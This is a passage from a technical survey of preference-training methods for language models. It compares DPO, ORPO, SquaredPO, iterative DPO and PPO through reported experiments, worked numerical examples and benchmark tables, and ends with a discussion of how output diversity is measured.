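The researchers therefore looked for penalties that are lowest at $t=1$ or above and still allow the DPO derivation. The chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues does not qualify, because it is lowest at about 0.57. They chose $\frac12(\log t)^2$, which earlier work had excluded because it is not convex, and called the method SquaredPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries with beta set to 0.01. The table shows win rates (%) against the model before training.

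| Epochs | SquaredPO | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

SquaredPO still made preferred responses less likely, but by a smaller amount than DPO. Under DPO, 99.6 per cent of the preferred responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch became less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO.

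SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse but barely improved on the starting model, with a win rate of 51 per cent. The reason may be that its formula divides each response's implicit reward by $t$, which makes the reward very large when a response becomes unlikely. If the rejected response loses 6 units of log-probability and the preferred one does not change, the margin is already about 24, compared with 0.06 in DPO, and the pair has almost no further influence. The method may be stable largely because it soon stops learning from each pair. After one epoch, DPO had the highest win rate of the three even though its preferred responses fell further in probability, but the differences were within the margin of error.

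### What ORPO's SFT term prevents

ORPO has an SFT term from the start. In the two-dimensional example, fine-tuning on the preferred token at the starting point moves the hidden state along (1, 1), away from the third token. A step of that size raises the preferred token's probability from 0.79 to 0.87 and cuts the third token's from 0.11 to 0.02. The rejected token's probability also rises slightly, from 0.11 to 0.12, because its output vector overlaps with the preferred one. The SFT term therefore keeps probability from moving to the third token, even if that token stands for a second story as good as the preferred one. It does not separate the preferred token from the rejected one, so ORPO relies on the odds-ratio term for that.

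The protection lasts only while lambda is small enough, as Hong and colleagues' Mistral runs showed. At the low values people normally use, displacement of the preferred response should be rare, and squeezing should be mild because the downward push is weak. These are inferences from the loss and one set of training curves. Razin and colleagues list ORPO among the methods that still need testing for displacement, and the IFEval score from Cho and colleagues does not show where ORPO moves probability.

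## 2024 to 2026: fixed pairs or fresh samples from the model

Most of the earlier remedies changed the loss but kept offline pairs, which exist before training starts. As the policy (the model being trained) changes, it begins to write responses unlike any in the data, which nobody has judged. With on-policy pairs, the policy writes both responses and a judge, usually a reward model, picks the better one. This brings back part of the work that DPO saved, so researchers wanted to know how much on-policy pairs help and why.

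### What the data cover

*The Importance of Online Data* explains the difference through coverage, which measures how well a dataset represents the responses a policy might write. If the reference model wrote the data, coverage depends on the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a policy writes a certain story half the time, but the reference model writes it once in a million attempts. Then $C$ is at least 500,000, and the story is almost certainly missing from the data. Global coverage means $C$ stays below some limit for every policy that training could produce. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The paper proves that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, while RLHF needs only local coverage.

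Suppose a reference model writes stories A and B half the time each and never writes C. If A and B are equally good, the policy should stay as it is. But if DPO fits the data almost perfectly and leaves the implicit rewards of A and B just 0.01 too low, then with beta at 0.1, each story's probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, and the missing 9.5 per cent goes to C. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference model never writes C. RLHF would penalise the policy as soon as it sampled C, but DPO can't apply this penalty because it doesn't sample from the policy during training.

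The guarantee for RLHF assumes that the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, which limits the KL divergence to $2R/\beta$. This limit is loose at common settings. Suppose the reference model writes C once in a million times, and a faulty reward model scores C at 1 and the other stories at −1. With beta at 1, the best policy still almost never writes C. With beta at 0.1, it writes C 99.8 per cent of the time.

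A dataset also doesn't have to contain every good story. In another of the paper's examples, two features describe each response: (1, 0) for the first, (0.5, 0.5) for the second and (0, 1) for the third. All three start out equally likely. If the data show only that the second beats the first, DPO shifts weight to the second feature, which helps the third response most. By the time the second is 2.7 times as likely as the first, the third is 7.4 times as likely as the first. This shift is useful if the third response really is the best, and harmful if it isn't.

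The paper's method, HyPO, keeps DPO's offline pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than PPO had in earlier work, so the lack of this penalty probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

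### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeatedly trains the model on its own responses. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic conversations and scored its replies with a reward model not used in training.

| Training | Reward score |
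|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

Training DPO on fresh samples from the model closed about 60 per cent of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies to DPO's in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent. When PPO was compared with iterative DPO, which uses fresh samples, GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies in 36 per cent of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28 per cent.

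The team had tuned PPO carefully, with large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model updated slowly towards the policy. This tuning explains little of the result on dialogue, where a basic version of PPO already scored 0.706, but it mattered far more for programming. On introductory problems from the APPS benchmark, basic PPO solved 18.0 per cent, the SFT model 38.6 per cent and tuned PPO 44.4 per cent. On the harder CodeContests problems, DPO solved none and often wrote meaningless code, although the SFT model it started from solved 15.2 per cent. That failure is weak evidence of how DPO would do on stories or advice.

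The safety experiment shows the effect of using pairs that don't resemble the model's own text. The SFT model had learned from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, while the preference pairs came from a separate safety dataset. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, an existing model.

| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
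| Extra SFT on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | +1.69 |

Fine-tuning on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO made the model both safer and more helpful. Iterative DPO then made it almost perfectly safe, but less helpful than the model with the extra fine-tuning and a single round of DPO. PPO improved both safety and helpfulness.

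### The same loss on different data

DPO and PPO differ in many ways besides their data, so *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges and relabelled four public datasets. Offline policies trained directly on these pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs, then labelled fresh samples from the policy at every step.

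At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, even though the team tried more settings for offline training. The gap was large for summaries and helpful conversations, and smaller for harmlessness and prompts from Chatbot Arena.

To find out why, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run. Training on those pairs in their original order reproduces the run. But when they shuffled the same pairs, the policy did little better on three of the four datasets than with ordinary offline data. Evidently, the right responses have to be used in training while the policy is likely to write them. Light shuffling did no harm, so samples can be slightly out of date.

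Using better responses did not close the gap either. The team generated both responses in every pair with a finished online policy, which wrote much better than the SFT model, but offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better. This fits the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described, in which lowering the probability of text the policy would rarely write mostly raises the probability of the output that was already most likely.

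Offline policies ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with less than 50 per cent for online policies, but the online policies wrote better responses. Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap in response quality but did not close it.

None of this work tested ORPO, but when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain SFT on the preferred responses, shuffled online data worked about as well as live sampling. ORPO with a small lambda is mostly SFT, so the point in training at which its pairs are sampled may matter less than it does for DPO.

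### When fresh samples matter most

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) built artificial tasks in which reward depended only on the length of the response. In one, the shortest response was best, although the reference model rarely wrote short ones. In another, the best length was 203 tokens, the average in the data.

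Fresher samples helped PPO find shorter responses faster in the first task, where short responses were best, but made little difference in the second, where the target was the average length. Lowering the probability of rejected responses, as DPO does, also helped mainly in the first task. DPO clearly beat SFT trained on the preferred responses there, but the two were about equal in the second task. DPO on fresh pairs combined both advantages and did best when the reference model was far from the target.

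If the same holds for fiction, fixed pairs may be enough to make a model's stories slightly warmer or more concise, while a style that the reference model seldom uses would require fresh samples. Fresh samples only help, though, if the model sometimes produces that style. If it does so once in a million attempts, sampling 25 stories per prompt won't find it, and the developer needs to run SFT on examples of the style first.

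Tajwar and colleagues describe both techniques as mode-seeking, meaning that they quickly concentrate probability on some good responses instead of raising the probability of all of them. This is efficient when any good response will do, but a reader who asks for several stories may want the other good ones too.

### Why a reward model can help

The benefit of fresh samples is puzzling because the reward model learned from the same human judgements as DPO, and no human judges the new responses. To study this, Swamy and colleagues compared DPO on fixed pairs with online DPO, using Reddit summaries and the same settings and number of training steps. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a pair. The online version's win rate, judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed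 about the same when the team trained on smaller fractions of the human data.

They explain both this gap and the reward model's greater accuracy with the hypothesis that judging is easier than writing. They compare judging to checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and writing to walking the maze, which requires choosing the right direction at every junction. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the preference pairs. Training against it then narrows the search to policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies.

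If the team's explanation is right, fresh samples should stop helping when writing is no harder than judging. In one test, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and the online advantage shrank to about 1 point. But coverage could also explain this, because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries and fixed pairs cover them better. In the second test, the summaries had their normal length, but the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a summary written by a person. Judging a summary then requires knowing the human one, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement, while another epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly. Coverage alone would not predict that result, so this test supports the team's explanation better than the first.

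They also nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, which hardly changed the win rate, so the benefit does not seem to come from the quantity of new pairs.

### Better samples for DPO

In 2025, researchers analysed how the quality of the responses affects each DPO update. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that if training could adjust each response separately, the change in a response's implicit reward would be proportional to

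$$p(x,y)\,\big[P_{\text{true}}(y)-P_{\theta}(y)\big]$$

where $p(x,y)$ is how often the response appears in the data, $P_{\text{true}}$ is its real chance of beating the responses it meets there, and $P_\theta$ is the chance that the current implicit rewards give it. At the start of training, $P_\theta$ is 0.5. A response that wins 80 per cent of its comparisons gets a push of 0.3, and one that wins 55 per cent gets 0.05, if both are equally common. A response that never appears gets none. In a real network, similar responses also move together, so the formula does not rule out likelihood displacement.

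Good responses should therefore appear often. Kim and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model and UltraFeedback. They replaced the preferred responses with the best of several samples from the model, using a reward model to score them. After DPO on these pairs, the model beat one trained on the original pairs 52.7 per cent of the time. A second round, with samples from the improved model, produced a model that beat the first-round model 52.1 per cent of the time and the original DPO model 58.6 per cent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two figures would imply only about 55 per cent for the third, so the estimates are probably noisy, but the model trained on fresher data won more often in all three comparisons.

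This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that better responses did not help. Those responses came from a policy far from the one being trained, while Kim and colleagues took theirs from the model itself.

### Iterative DPO step by step

Iterative DPO works in rounds:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model, a language model or a person judges them.
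3. The developer pairs a high-ranked response with a low-ranked one.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. The new policy writes the responses for the next round, and usually also becomes the new reference model.

With 60,000 prompts, 25 responses per prompt and 200 tokens per response, one round requires 300 million generated tokens and 1.5 million judgements. Offline DPO requires neither. But iterative DPO is still easier to run than PPO, because sampling, judging and training can run one after another, and the policy does not have to share memory with a reward model and a critic.

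Fresh pairs reduce the mismatch between the data and the policy, but they do not prevent displacement or over-optimisation. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, each model had written both of its own responses, and DPO still made it refuse less. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, online win rates eventually fell too, and the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data that the preference model had learned from. If the judge favours long answers, every round repeats that bias.

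Replacing the reference model after each round also weakens the KL penalty. If every round reached its optimum under the same reward, the policy after $T$ rounds would be

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference model. Ten rounds with beta at 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round with beta at 0.01. The table applies this to the three bedtime stories from the derivation of DPO, whose rewards were 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

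| Rounds at beta 0.1 | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 10 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | over 0.9999 |

Kim and colleagues prove something similar for a simplified model with numerical answers. Over successive rounds, the answers converge on the correct one and their variance shrinks to zero, which in open-ended generation would mean losing all variety. If every round used the original reference model, the optimum would not move after the first round, and real runs usually stop well short of the optimum.

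### How published recipes changed

Four well-documented recipes for open models show changes in both the data and DPO's place in training, but not a simple move from fixed pairs to fresh ones. They are *Zephyr* (2023) from Hugging Face, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) from Meta, and *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), both from the Allen Institute for AI. For Olmo 3, the table describes the Think models, which reason at length before they answer.

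| Recipe | Source of the pairs | Change to the DPO loss | Place of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Several other models, scored by GPT-4 | None | Last stage, after SFT |
| Llama 3 | Recent Llama models, judged by people | SFT term; formatting tokens left out | After SFT in each of six rounds |
| Tulu 3 | Its own SFT model and other models, judged by GPT-4o | Length normalisation | Between SFT and reinforcement learning |
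| Olmo 3 Think | A large Qwen 3 model preferred to a small one | Length normalisation | Between SFT and reinforcement learning |

Llama 3's training came closest to iterative DPO. Meta trained mainly on the newest comparisons, which came from the best models of earlier rounds, so that the pairs would resemble the policy's outputs. It also tried on-policy methods such as PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation on large models and performed better. This contrasts with Xu and colleagues' results, although Meta's DPO pairs were much fresher than those in an ordinary offline dataset.

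Olmo 3 went back to responses from other models, but it no longer relied on DPO for the final result. A later reinforcement learning stage supplied fresh samples. In Tulu 3, the reinforcement learning stage covered mathematics and instructions that a program can check, so DPO was the last stage to use comparisons of open-ended answers.

None of these four recipes uses ORPO. ORPO's best-known large-scale use is a Zephyr model with 141 billion parameters. Hugging Face, Argilla and KAIST trained it on about 7,000 preference pairs and released it in April 2024.

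## 2025 and 2026: DPO and ORPO compared under equal conditions

By late 2024 there were more than ten well-known alternatives to DPO, and Zhao and colleagues noted that each was claimed to outperform it. These claims were hard to trust because the experiments differed in starting model, dataset and tuning effort. The data alone can matter more than the choice of method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which better preference data improved results by 8 per cent, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5 per cent.

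ASFT, a one-stage method closely related to ORPO, is a typical case. Wang, Sun and colleagues (*ASFT*, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with several methods, using the same learning rate for all of them. That rate was ten times the best value that later tuning found for DPO on a model of the same size. They reported Arena-Hard win rates of 32.5 per cent for ASFT, 31.8 for DPO and 28.4 for ORPO. With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

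Zhao and colleagues trained the same Llama model with seven methods on identical pairs. After one epoch, the length-controlled win rate was 48.0 per cent for SimPO, 38.0 for DPO and 22.9 for ORPO, no better than before training. With three epochs and further tuning, SimPO reached 48.4 and DPO 43.7, so about half of SimPO's lead over DPO depended on the settings.

### What ORPO's preference term already contains

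Gorbatovski and colleagues released a much more thorough comparison in February 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. ORPO did not fit the same experiment as DPO at first, because it had no separate SFT stage and no beta. They began by asking whether ORPO needed its SFT term.

Write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the length-normalised probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The sigmoid of the log odds ratio is

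$$\sigma(\log\text{OR})=\frac{\text{OR}}{1+\text{OR}}=\frac{P_w(1-P_l)}{P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)}$$

and taking the negative logarithm splits ORPO's preference term into three parts:

$$-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)+\log\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The first part is the SFT loss, and the second falls as the rejected response becomes less likely. Together they form ASFT's preference term. For the pair with probabilities 0.40 and 0.30, the three parts are 0.916, 0.357 and −0.777, which add up to 0.496, as before.

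Gorbatovski and colleagues inferred that a separate SFT term might be redundant. The algebra makes this plausible but does not prove it, because the third part also depends on $P_w$ and partly offsets the first, reducing the upward push on the preferred response from 1 to 0.65 in this example. Dropping the SFT term also removes ORPO's protection against both responses becoming less likely.

### Two changes to ORPO

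The first change was to move SFT into its own stage and drop the SFT term from the loss. The second was to multiply the log odds ratio by a beta:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\text{OR}\big)$$

The original preference term has a beta of 1. In Hugging Face's trainer, the setting called beta is actually lambda, a different parameter. With a smaller beta, the odds ratio between the preferred and rejected responses must be larger to reach the same loss. For the loss to fall to 0.127, the ratio must reach 7.4 when beta is 1 and 55 when beta is 0.5. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.4, the rejected one must fall to 0.083 in the first case and 0.012 in the second.

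The table shows the effect of the first change on Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback as the data for both stages.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Adding an SFT stage did not help ORPO while the SFT term stayed in the loss. Keeping the stage but removing the term raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 10 points and brought ORPO level with DPO. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect in length-normalised DPO, where adding an SFT term lowered the score from 44.3 to 39.9 per cent.

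The comparison may be slightly unfair to one-stage ORPO. It did best with lambda at 1, the largest of the four values Gorbatovski and colleagues tried. A larger lambda would have made the SFT term relatively weaker and might have narrowed the gap.

Tuning beta added another 3.5 points on AlpacaEval in a separate set of runs, and 7 points on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model. The best values for chat and summaries were between 0.2 and 0.7, so ORPO did best with a stronger contrast than in its original form. Hong and colleagues had wanted a mild contrast because the model was still learning what kind of text to write, but that reason mostly no longer applies after a separate SFT stage.

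### Pairwise and pointwise losses

With both changes in place, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods over at least six values of beta each and, for most methods, several learning rates. All their experiments together took about 651 GPU-days, which helps to explain why so few papers tune their baselines properly. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT on the UltraChat conversations and preference training on UltraFeedback:

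| Method | Type of loss | AlpacaEval, best run (%) | AlpacaEval, mean of best three (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
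| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss also depends on the level of each score, so it pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected response's score down even when the preferred response already scores far higher.

ORPO and ASFT both use the log odds as their score and differ only in the type of loss. ORPO's best run was 7.4 points higher than ASFT's. DPO and ORPO use the same type of loss with different scores, and their best runs were 1.4 points apart, with a standard error of about 0.8 on each. ORPO had the best single run but the lowest three-run average of the pairwise methods, which suggests it needs more careful tuning. The results give little support to the advice in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that most developers should choose SimPO by default.

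On this model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on every benchmark. If the type of loss made no difference, this split would occur once in 70 times (p = 0.014). The same split appeared with Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. With Llama 3.2 3B, the two groups overlapped on AlpacaEval, and on Reddit summaries every method except ASFT won between 90 and 93 per cent of comparisons.

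Scoring on the mathematics tests did not depend on a model's judgement. With Qwen 2.5 14B, average accuracy over six tests was 32.8 per cent for both DPO and ORPO, and between 30.8 and 31.0 per cent for the four pointwise methods. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the two groups' averages were close.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's limited capacity. Some prompts have high scores for all their responses and others have low ones. These differences don't affect a pairwise loss, but a pointwise loss also trains the model to correct each prompt's overall level, which leaves less capacity for ranking difficult pairs. They tested this on very small networks that scored artificial pairs. When some prompts had raised scores, networks with three hidden units ranked more pairs correctly if trained with pairwise losses, but this advantage disappeared in networks with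 more than four. Without the raised scores, there was no gap at any size. These results support the explanation, although the networks did not generate text.

The same insensitivity to level also allows likelihood displacement. In the worked example where the chosen answer's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the rejected answer's falls from 0.30 to 0.176, ORPO's preference term improves, while ASFT's worsens, rising slightly from 1.561 to 1.580. ASFT therefore discourages this outcome, yet it had the lowest scores on chat, so preventing displacement evidently does not guarantee better answers.

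### Twenty losses on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants, including ORPO, in a single codebase. Li ran each method five times, training Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on pairs of its own solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. ORPO had the highest average accuracy, at 53.9 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for DPO.

The p-value for that gap was 0.013. With 19 comparisons, however, there is a better than even chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck. Li therefore required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026, and ORPO's lead did not meet that threshold.

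Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains, but the evidence is too weak to show this. If a 4-point gap can fail the test, the test cannot rule out differences of a few points. SFT scored 54.4 per cent at the same model size, so ORPO's lead may come from its SFT term.

Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, at 38.2 per cent. Li ran it with a beta of 0.1, while Meng and colleagues had used 2 to 2.5. Even with shared code and data, a comparison is unfair if the settings suit some methods and not others. A software bug had also kept the training data in the same order across repeats. Li fixed it and reran five methods at this size, not including ORPO, and their ranking did not change.

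The ranking depended on model size. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, using the corrected runs where Li had them.

| Model size | Before training (%) | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO went from last place to first, and DPO overtook SFT. Much of SimPO's rise came from how the models formatted their answers. The main score counts an answer only if the model presents it in a set form, which is why the 3-billion-parameter model did so badly. Under a looser rule, that model scored 62.9 per cent before any training. At 7 billion parameters, DPO came first under the looser rule with 85.0 per cent, and SimPO came fourth of five with 81.0. DPO beat SFT under both rules. Li tested ORPO only at 1.5 billion parameters, so the study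 doesn't show whether ORPO would still beat DPO in a larger model.

The choice of method also mattered much less outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.5 points apart on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### When ORPO's simplicity still pays

ORPO needs no reference model even in its two-stage form, so it keeps its memory advantage. Wang and colleagues found that ASFT, which also has no reference model, used 16.7 per cent less peak memory and took 13 per cent less time than training with one. That time saving is far below the 56 per cent that Hong and colleagues reported for ORPO.

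Skipping the SFT stage saves less than it seems to. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that SFT on 5 to 10 per cent of UltraChat (roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations) was enough for the methods to reach at least 95 per cent of their full-data scores. With less than that, DPO and IPO did better than ORPO.

One-stage ORPO best suits someone who has a pretrained model and a single preference dataset, and who cares more about getting a working assistant from one short run than getting the best possible one. It offers little to someone who starts from a finished assistant, since there is no SFT stage left to skip, and it can make that assistant worse. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three small assistants. ORPO cut the MT-Bench score of Llama 3.2 3B from 6.33 to 2.12 and that of Qwen3 4B from 7.35 to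 5.41, but barely changed SmolLM3 3B. The researchers did not tune the methods, so unsuitable settings probably caused these drops. DPO, also untuned, stayed within 0.15 points of the starting score on all three.

### How far the results apply to open-ended generation

Li's results are a poor guide to stories or advice, because a GSM8K problem has one correct answer and part of the score depends on the answer's format. Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests were closer to open-ended generation, since UltraFeedback includes creative writing and AlpacaEval consists of general requests. However, Arena-Hard is mostly technical problem-solving, and models judged all the responses on these benchmarks. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) points out that studies of the side effects of preference training rarely examine creative writing.

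Sinha and colleagues did report separate scores for writing and roleplay:

| Model | Writing: before, DPO, ORPO | Roleplay: before, DPO, ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 3.80, 2.90, 4.00 | 3.95, 3.75, 4.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.70, 6.30, 1.70 | 6.40, 6.05, 1.65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.35, 7.50, 6.20 | 7.20, 6.80, 4.10 |

DPO lowered the roleplay score of every model and the writing score of two, although it slightly raised the overall scores of Llama and Qwen. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so the smaller changes may be noise, but an average across tasks can rise even when scores on the open-ended ones fall.

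All of these chat benchmarks also grade answers one at a time, so a model that writes the same good story every time can score as well as one that writes a hundred different ones. DPO and ORPO may therefore score equally on AlpacaEval and still differ greatly in variety.

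## 2023 to 2026: measuring the loss of diversity

Researchers have to sample many answers and compare them to find out whether a model writes the same story every time. They distinguish within-prompt diversity, which is how much answers to the same prompt differ, from across-prompt diversity, which is how much answers to different prompts differ. A model that always writes the same sea story when asked for a sea story, and the same ghost story when asked for a ghost story, has across-prompt diversity but no within-prompt diversity.

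### Words, meanings and ideas

The simplest measures count distinct word sequences. One of them, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides the number of different sequences of one to five tokens by the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary, to correct for differences in output length.

Embedding measures compare meanings. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and the embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different answers a set effectively contains:

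$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of answers. For 16 answers, the score is 1 if all are identical and 16 if no two have anything in common.

A third approach groups answers by idea. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), a language model labels each pair of answers as similar or not, and answers linked by a chain of similar pairs form one cluster. If story A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three count as one idea even if A and C have little in common. Diversity is measured as the entropy of the clusters. Ten answers split evenly between two ideas score 0.69, and ten split nine to one score 0.33.

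These measures can disagree, as two sets of story openings show:

| Set | Openings | Different words | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A keeper tended the lighthouse. One hermit minded his beacon. Some recluse guarded that lamp. | 15 of 15 | 1 |
| 2 | The girl married a ghost. The girl robbed a bank. The girl became a judge. | 9 of 15 | 3 |

Counting words makes the first set more varied, although all three openings tell the same story.

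The same thing happens with real models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled stories from Olmo 3 7B before and after the training that produced its Think version. After training, the wording was more varied (the EAD score rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but the stories were more similar (the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20). By a third measure, based on whether one text contradicts another, the finished model's stories still counted as logically different.

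Average pairwise distance and the Vendi score can rank sets differently even when both are calculated from the same similarities. Suppose a model writes four stories that form two identical pairs, and the pairs have nothing in common. The average distance is 0.67 and the Vendi score is 2. If every story is instead 0.5 away from every other, the average distance falls to 0.5 but the Vendi score rises to 2.9. A reader who asked for four different stories would presumably prefer the second set.

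None of these measures accounts for quality. A model that produces off-topic text can score well on all of them, which matters whenever a study uses an untrained base model as its starting point.

### The early finding about RLHF

The distinction between within-prompt and across-prompt diversity comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, October 2023). According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the paper, RLHF reduced both.

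This evidence came from reinforcement learning with PPO. DPO has the same theoretical optimum, but real training runs stop well short of it, so researchers had to measure DPO's effect separately.

### ORPO's own figures

Hong and colleagues adopted the distinction in their ORPO paper. They took 160 prompts from AlpacaEval, sampled five answers to each at a temperature of 1, and embedded the answers with Google's Gemini Pro. The table shows average similarity, so lower numbers mean more variety.

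| Model | Training | Answers to the same prompt | Answers to different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | SFT, then DPO | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Phi-2 | ORPO | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2 7B | SFT, then DPO | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2 7B | ORPO | 0.90 | 0.51 |

(The formula printed in the paper could never give a value above 0.25, so these are evidently plain averages.)

ORPO's answers to the same prompt were clearly more alike than DPO's on Phi-2, but only barely on Llama-2. If all pairs of answers were equally similar, the Phi-2 figures would correspond to a Vendi score of about 1.5 out of 5 for ORPO and 1.9 for DPO. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens, while DPO leaves a smoother distribution.

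ORPO's answers varied more across prompts than DPO's on both models. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that ORPO's answers were more specific to the instruction. That is plausible, since an answer about tulips should differ from one about tax, but it means the second column measures relevance as much as variety.

ORPO started from the pretrained model and trained with its SFT term for up to ten epochs, while DPO started from a model that had received one epoch of SFT. The extra imitation training could explain ORPO's narrower answers even if the odds-ratio term had no effect.

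The DPO models also did poorly on the paper's AlpacaEval tests, so some of their variety may have been errors. The table has no row for SFT alone, so it can't show how much, if at all, either method reduced diversity. The small gap on Llama-2 is weak evidence of a real difference, because the comparison used only five answers per prompt at one temperature and had no error bars.

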